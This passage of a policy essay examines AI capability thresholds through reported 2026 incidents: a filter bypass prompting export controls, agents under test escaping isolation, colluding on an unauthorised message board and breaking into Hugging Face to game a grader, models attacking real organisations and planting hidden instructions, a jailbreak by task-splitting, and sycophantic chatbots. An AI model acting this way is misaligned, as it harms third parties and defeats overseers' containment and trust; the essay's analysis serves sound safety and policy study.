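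Officials and unnamed sources gave other reasons for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. He said the administration had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government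 to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details it could act on. If Sacks is right, a more cooperative company with the same model might have avoided the order.

Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). Loveless calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative move because the government can stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Customers can recover from a few weeks without a model, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or take back an ability that a foreign intelligence service has already used.

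The same reasoning applies to any highly capable model. No developer knows how to make safeguards that nobody can bypass, and Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government avoided that result by treating only models at the level of Mythos as a threat, but it had not defined that level.

Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, a former export control official in the George W. Bush administration, called the wider policy "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". A trigger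 with a published threshold would have made it easier to tell a security decision from a political one.

### One skill, two uses

A programmer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it both start by looking for its flaws. Both then often write code that exploits a flaw. Defenders do this to prove that the flaw is real and to decide how urgently to fix it, while attackers go on to use the code against somebody else's computer without permission. A test of the model cannot measure permission, because permission depends on who the user is and who owns the computer.

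A capability trigger for finding flaws therefore almost inevitably covers defensive tools too. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software and led to 118 entries in the public register that maintainers use to track repairs. A ban on AI that finds unknown flaws without human help would cover TitanCA as well as a criminal's tool. Moussouris told Axios that "all AI models need to be able to help defenders in exactly this way".

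The June order cut off many people who posed no threat. Anthropic's Glasswing partners, chosen for their defensive work, lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed available to attackers, and an order against Anthropic could not have removed Kimi. Signatories of the open letter pointed out that Chinese models with published weights were only months behind the best American ones.

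A trigger based on writing exploits might work better than one based on finding flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, while its lead in finding flaws was less clear. Also, fewer ordinary programmers need to write exploits than to find flaws. But professional defenders do need to write them, so the trigger would still catch lawful work.

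### Filters with a safety margin

Anthropic faced the same problem with Fable 5, whose filters have to decide which requests to allow. The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine a conversation and block the answer when a request or response looks dangerous. Because the classifiers sometimes miss a harmful request, Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra zone a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

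The margin also limits the damage when somebody gets past the filters. Anthropic classes a bypass as minor if it unlocks only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be harmful, as narrow if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and as universal if it unlocks many such behaviours. It classes all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor.

The rarer attackers are, the more harmless requests a wider margin blocks for each additional harmful one. Suppose a million security-related requests arrive, 1,000 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the attackers' requests and 2 percent of everyone else's stops 950 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones. Widening the margin to block 99 percent and 6 percent stops another 40 harmful requests and another 39,960 harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for each additional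 harmful one. That may be worthwhile if one attack could shut down a power grid, but may not be if it would only steal a password.

Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It concedes that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. The 99 percent figure covers only that one technique and does not measure how well the filter would stop a different one.

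When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. This reduces the burden on honest programmers, who still get an answer. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that identified the same flaws. If those tests are right, Opus 4.8 could give an attacker nearly everything the new filter blocks, and the filter's main effect may have been to settle the dispute with the government.

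Security professionals had complained that the original filters already blocked routine defensive work. After the models returned, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and argued that hiding flaws from defenders doesn't make them disappear. Her firm works on software vulnerabilities, so she has a professional interest in broad access, but she also knows better than most how the filters hinder defensive work.

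Anthropic has proposed a way to judge the next bypass before anyone switches off a model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

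Anthropic's tests suggest a low score for the Amazon bypass on the first criterion. The main dispute was over the second, because officials thought the bypass gave access to much more than the report demonstrated. A shared scale would not have settled that disagreement, but both sides would have known which experiment to run.

### What the loss figures assume

In July 2026, three weeks after the controls ended, Anterola and colleagues published the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much harm a regulator should expect from a model at this level. They based the estimate on the expected-harm formula and used Mythos Preview as their model.

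Their baseline is $500 billion a year in global cybercrime losses. That estimate comes from scaling up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and comparing the results with global spending on cybersecurity. The total includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI were far smaller, at $16.6 billion in 2024, because most victims never report.

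Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate what the model would add to each if anyone could use it:

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Loss without AI | Extra harm with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft through fake messages | 80 million | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
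| Fraudulent business emails | 2 million | $85 billion | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover at large companies | 50,000 | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| Data theft and extortion at large companies | 25,000 | $50 billion | $6 billion |
| Chains of unknown flaws used on well-defended organisations | 2,500 | $25 billion | $0.06 billion |
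| Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | $35 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | $18 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Compromise on a national scale | 12 | $12 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The researchers assumed nearly every value other than the total and the results of the simulated network attack. Because the rows must add up to $500 billion, raising one baseline loss means lowering another.

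Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would attract less skilled attackers to the difficult targets in the seventh and eighth rows, and that 99 percent of these attackers' attempts would fail. These two assumptions matter a great deal for the June order because unknown software flaws are most directly useful in the seventh row and, to some extent, the eighth. The modelled extra harm in the two rows is only about $0.24 billion, but it would be $3 billion if the additional attempts succeeded as often as existing ones do.

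The second assumption concerns defenders' use of AI, which the headline figures leave out. When the researchers assume that defensive AI prevents half of the extra harm in the first four rows, the total for public access falls from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion, nearly all from attacks on large companies. That remainder grows by $3 billion for every 10 percentage points added to the model's completion rate on the simulated attack, so it is $12 billion lower for a model at GPT-5.5's level than for Mythos Preview.

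These numbers allow a rough estimate of the harm the June order prevented. Anterola and colleagues assume that ordinary safety filters cut the extra harm from attacks on large companies to 55 percent of what it would be without them. That leaves $9.9 billion a year in extra harm from a filtered model at Mythos Preview's level and $3.3 billion from one at GPT-5.5's. If attackers who lost Fable 5 moved to GPT-5.5, the order prevented harm at a rate of $6.6 billion a year, or about $330 million over its 18 days. The estimate depends on every unsourced assumption behind these numbers and leaves out the effect on defenders, who also lost access. It would be much higher if Fable 5 could do things that no rival could, and close to zero if Anthropic's tests accurately reflect what the bypass made possible.

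Anterola and colleagues also break the release multiplier into parts:

s = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of attackers who can get access, C is how much of the model's ability they can use, T is how many requests they can make, D is the chance that monitoring misses them, and L is leakage by other routes, such as theft. Filters reduce C, and a bypass raises it again. The Commerce Department's order was meant to reduce A, but it sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is an attacker. Because Anthropic could not sort users this way, A fell to zero, but defenders lost access too.

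### The proposed floor

Anterola and colleagues use this work to derive a minimum trigger for all developers. The lowest step would apply when a model completes the whole simulated network attack, using a fixed amount of computing and the same surrounding software each time. Further steps would apply when a model finds and exploits real flaws without help, and then when it breaks into well-defended targets. A developer whose model reaches the lowest step would have to add safeguards, but this would not determine whether it may release the model. The researchers chose the lowest step because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, not because of their dollar figures.

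To prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model completes the attack even once, so one lucky run is still enough. For one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25 percent. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of runs would set off the trigger 40 percent of the time in a test of 10 runs and 79 percent of the time in a test of 30. The number of runs therefore partly determines how many models set off the trigger, and regulators would need to choose that number as carefully as the threshold.

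The floor would have covered both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whereas officials in June treated only the Mythos models as a threat. No existing body could enforce the floor. An auditor could run the simulated attack today, but could not verify a developer's claims about access without data on how often impostors pass the developer's identity checks and how often its monitoring fails.

### Restricting users instead of the model

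Lutnick's exemption of 26 June based access on a list of trusted partners instead of nationality. Anthropic describes the organisations on the list as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Vetted access keeps the ability available to the people with the strongest claim to it. In Anterola and colleagues' model, it also reduces the extra harm much more than filters do, if the vetting works.

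The researchers assume that identity checks stop petty criminals far more often than government hackers, the users Lutnick said he feared most. They still give government hackers a multiplier of 0.09, so almost all of the reduction for them has to come from monitoring and limits on use. Vetting also does nothing about leakage. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026, before the June release, unauthorised outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted version of Mythos.

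OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement a little over two months later. On 1 September 2026 it said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack ability. According to OpenAI's policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

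A law banning models at the Critical level would have taken GPT-6 Astra away from everyone, including people who use it for mathematics or office work. OpenAI's approach lets them keep using the model, but it relies on the same kind of filters that Amazon's researchers got past in June. Because refusals separate the public version from the restricted one, a universal bypass would remove that separation.

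Vetted access also favours organisations already known to the government or the developer. Small security firms, volunteers who maintain open-source software and defenders outside the United States find it harder to get approved, although attackers target them too. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

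## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how capable the agents were. The US government had worried in June about what people might do with a capable model, but nobody had told these agents to break in.

### The attack and the damage

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety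 organisation.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

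According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data and put portions of it in public repositories. They used an account and a computing environment that belonged to customers of two other companies. OpenAI did not estimate the cost of the damage, but neither report describes harm close to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

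Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its systems. By then agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

### A better test score

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate correct answers without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check their records and reject answers obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues interpret the attack on Hugging Face mainly as an attempt to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received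 full marks.

OpenAI instead describes the motive as a search for solutions to the tasks. The two accounts overlap, since among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators judged the scoring system to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, though they had little time to check these classifications. On either account, the agents broke into a company to do better on a test, and neither report found that they set out to harm it.

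The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The investigation did not cover whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

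### What the thresholds covered

OpenAI described the two models without giving a danger level for either. It had classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattack ability in April, so the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably at least High. In September it called GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach Critical, which implies that it had placed neither of the July models at that level. It may never have classified the research model.

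The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for models rated High. Only models rated Critical also need them during development. For the July 2026 test, the company had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, because they would have made the model seem less capable than it was. Protection during the test therefore depended on isolating the agents, and the isolation failed.

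Models from a line already rated dangerous at cyberattacks proved able to carry one out, so in that sense the thresholds were accurate about ability. The attack also resembled part of OpenAI's description of Critical, since the agents found previously unknown flaws and, in OpenAI's words, attacked "hardened production environments" without human help. But hundreds of agents did this together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, partly because some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks. They also caution that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped, since the agents never found a general way to fool the grader. Tests of what a model can do may have to account for how many copies of it can work together, as well as how much computing each copy gets.

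The thresholds were less useful for predicting who would attack. Most company thresholds are written for a person who uses a model to cause harm. Anterola and colleagues likewise estimated almost no extra harm from a model that only its developer can use, because their formula counts outside attackers who gain access. In July there were no outside attackers, and the developer's own staff started the agents. The harm may still have been small enough to fit the estimate, but the formula has no term for a system that attacks on its own from inside the company.

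OpenAI had warnings from its agents' behavior. In May, agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The company took a compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. CyberScoop reported that the company considered the episode as much a failure of alignment as of security.

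### From ability to action

No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. In ordinary work, an agent given an impossible task usually tells the user that it cannot be done. These agents rarely gave up, and when they had no legitimate route left, they spent their remaining time on illegitimate ones.

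Other agents made it easier to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them, so whether an agent attacked depended heavily on its circumstances. Some of the difference between these rates is due to selection, because many agents found the board while they were already looking for ways to cheat.

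OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Training sometimes rewarded it for solving tasks by unauthorised means, and OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common as training went on. The model's large share of the attackers suggests that this training mattered, but the reports do not give the number of agents launched with each model, so the two models' rates of attack can't be compared.

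Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher because that would be social engineering. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

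After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get, which do not remove any of the model's skills.

### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

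Three models behaved differently when they came across real targets:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and it did not stop for that reason in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
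- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic is cautiously hopeful that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were told to attack and were misinformed about where they were. That explanation fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the mistake. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

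The breaches needed much less skill than the one at Hugging Face. The models used basic techniques against poorly protected systems and found no complex flaws. A trigger based on the ability to find unknown flaws would therefore have measured a skill these breaches did not require. Many older models could probably use the same techniques, though they might not persist as long.

### What AISI's tests measured

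AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so they had no need to break out. AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, including against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools.

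According to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI was also unsure how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day, and that some attempts across the two sets of tests succeeded.

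AISI tested seven models. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, which leaves nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. If the 122 runs were split equally, each model had about 17, so Mythos 5 overstepped in about half of its runs and Sol in about one in 17. The other five models never did. Because Sol overstepped in only one run, its rate could easily have been zero or twice as high.

In September AISI reported on a separate test in which every target was simulated. GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other organisations rely on, in 29.2 percent of its runs without anyone asking for one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. These rates depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds, so Astra may be more inclined to attack, better at attacking, or both. For example, if both models had tried in 30 percent of runs, success in 97 percent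 of attempts for Astra and 21 percent for Sol would have produced about the same rates as those reported.

| Test | Internet access | Runs in which agents overstepped | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym, July | Blocked, but agents got around the block | About 700 of tens of thousands joined the attack on Hugging Face | Break-in at Hugging Face, private data and code taken |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, from April | Left open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 reviewed | Three organisations breached |
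| AISI's live test, July | Open on purpose | 10 of 122 | None known |
| AISI's simulation, reported in September | Targets all simulated | 29.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol | No real targets |

These percentages don't estimate how often a model would attack somebody in ordinary use. All of the tests gave agents cyberattack tasks and turned off normal safeguards, and most users do neither. The rates are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, as the two AISI tests did.

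Low rates can still matter when there are many tasks. If Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 applied to ten million agent tasks, there would be about 425 break-ins. There is no reason to expect the same rate outside cyber tests, but that uncertainty also means a company cannot treat a rate of one in 23,500 as zero.

### Did the thresholds matter?

Supporters of capability triggers can point out that advanced models were behind all these incidents. OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, and nearly all the attacking agents came from two of the strongest. Five of the seven models in AISI's live test never overstepped. On this reading, the thresholds identified the right systems, but the rules attached to them were too weak. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, also cites the Hugging Face incident.

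But developers mostly test their newest models, so those models have the most opportunities to misbehave in a test. The Anthropic breaches also took little skill. Sol made up a small share of the Hugging Face attackers, which is hard to explain by ability if the research model was only similar to it in scale. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that only a very capable group of agents could have got as far into Hugging Face as this one did.

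Critics of the thresholds can reply that the harm came before release and was small. Rules about release had no bearing on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the harm was small partly because of the agents' goals. One agent noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, although it continued the intrusion. An attacker who wanted to destroy data could have done so with the same access.

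Luck may also have limited the damage. Early on 12 July many agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same time, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence that a similar incident would also do little harm.

Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold requires once a model has crossed it. A rule requiring stronger containment during testing could have applied to the research model, but a rule about release could not. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, however, so the containment has to be in place before the first dangerous test. A regulator could base that requirement on training compute or the previous model's abilities, though this would sometimes impose precautions on models that turned out to be harmless.

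## Serious harms from AI systems that crossed no listed threshold

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a skill that OpenAI's policy already listed as dangerous. Other harms have involved abilities for which the developer had no threshold, or ones so ordinary that nobody would have thought to list them. Most of the reported cases involve chatbots talking to people in distress.

### Chatbots, suicide and violence

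Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI the same year. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the victims had died by suicide. The suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users.

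A San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped twelve such cases into one proceeding (*Order Re*, 2026). In their petition, the plaintiffs blame design choices: a memory that stored intimate details, a show of human empathy, heightened sycophancy and constant availability. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

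Some cases concern violence against others. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police say an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged the account for planning gun violence, but she opened another.

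The victims' lawyers claim that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that the company's public relations side overruled them. OpenAI says this is false, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

These are mostly allegations, and a court may find that ChatGPT made no difference in some of the cases. But even if every allegation is true, no capability threshold would have applied. Any modern chatbot can remember a conversation, sound sympathetic and agree with the user.

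### The update that agreed too much

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was more sycophantic than intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

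The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its checks for severe harm covered dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of the safety tests that could block a release concerned malicious users, but the people most at risk from a sycophantic model were ordinary users asking for advice.

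OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The two versions had much the same abilities, so a capability test would have given similar results for both. OpenAI then promised that behaviour problems could block a launch, and in 2026 they blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Small percentages of a very large number

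OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

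OpenAI cautions that the estimates could change substantially and that the groups overlap. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are already suicidal. Marginal risk depends on how often the chatbot changes what happens next.

If the model led one in 100,000 of the people who showed signs of suicide risk each week to kill themselves, it would cause about 620 deaths a year among 1.2 million such people a week. If it also persuaded two in 100,000 to seek help that saved them, it would save about 1,250 lives a year and do more good than harm overall. Nobody has published reliable values for either rate. Both are far too small for a laboratory test to detect, and an update could change both without changing the model's capabilities.

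The same report gives some evidence that training can improve a model's behavior. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent across the three areas. In a set of difficult conversations about suicide, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77 to 91 percent. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran most of the tests, and the clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Better answers are also a proxy, since nobody measured whether fewer users came to harm.

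### Espionage without a cyber threshold

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group that the company is highly confident worked for the Chinese state. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80 to 90 percent of the work.

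The attackers succeeded in only a few cases, according to Anthropic. They got past Claude's safety training by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. They relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools, and Claude sometimes made up passwords or reported public information as secret. The campaign therefore depended more on speed and persistence than on a rare skill such as finding unknown software flaws.

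Anthropic's scaling policy set no threshold for any of this. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI rules, lists two abilities that call for stronger safeguards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research. Anthropic had been measuring cyber ability anyway, and reported that this ability had doubled in six months.

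A cyber threshold might not have helped. OpenAI had one at the time and did not rate GPT-5, released that August, as High for cyberattack ability. If Anthropic had adopted the same threshold and judged its own models similarly, the rule would probably not have applied to the model that the spies used. Anthropic ended the campaign by monitoring the accounts and closing them, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a model with published weights on their own computers.

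### Persuasion on and off the list

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion. The first version of its safety policy, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the lawsuits, on the borderline of Medium for persuasion, a level that allowed release. The persuasion test measured changes in people's political opinions, but the lawsuits describe months of private conversation with people who had come for help or company.

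On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for users, such as a ban on political campaigning, and by looking for organised influence operations. Ten days later it finished releasing the sycophantic update. The policy change did not cause the failure, because nobody had judged the update to be unusually persuasive.

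Within five months, Google DeepMind made the opposite decision about much the same ability, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result.

AI's ability to persuade has since become more impressive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from AISI and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is the stronger evidence, because people gave up money instead of only reporting a change of mind.

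A trigger for persuasion would still cover much useful work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Charities and public health agencies could use the same skill to raise money or encourage vaccination.

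The harm also depends on factors that the experiments do not measure. If a campaign's chatbots talked to a million voters and changed 1 percent of their votes, those 10,000 votes could decide a close election but would make no difference in most others. People in an experiment have agreed to take part, whereas a campaign has to get voters to start a conversation and keep reading. If the campaign did swing an election, the damage might never appear as deaths or dollars, the only units in the usual legal definition of catastrophe.

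### Catastrophe by small steps

Some researchers argue that the worst outcomes could come from changes like these without any sudden disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out one version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
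2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition pushes companies and countries to make the substitution, because those that hold back fall behind.
4. Once institutions depend less on people, the people who run them have less reason to respond to strikes, protests or votes.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. Companies that grow rich on AI can influence governments, for example, and governments can use AI to shape culture.
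6. Eventually people cannot reverse the process, and they may be unable to secure even their basic needs.

Every AI system in this account could be doing exactly what its owner asks. There is no attack, so there are no attempts to count in the expected-harm formula. There is also no single model whose abilities a regulator could test in advance. A trigger based on the general ability to replace human workers would cover the second step, but would also prohibit most of what companies hope to gain from AI.

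The first and fourth steps have some historical support. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Norway is a well-known counterexample, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so its example is more encouraging for countries that already have such institutions than for those that don't.

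When Kulveit posted the paper on the LessWrong forum, some readers objected that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and avoid it. But knowing about a race does not let anyone leave it safely. A company whose adviser correctly predicts the long-run result may still have to automate to survive the next year. Advisers might also make it easier for governments and companies to agree on limits, which would help more, but this is speculative.

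A second objection is economic. Pensioners live on what they own without working, and people who own AI companies could do the same. That would require governments to keep protecting property and most people to own something. Pensioners today can also vote, and their governments still need workers, so their security is only limited evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works.

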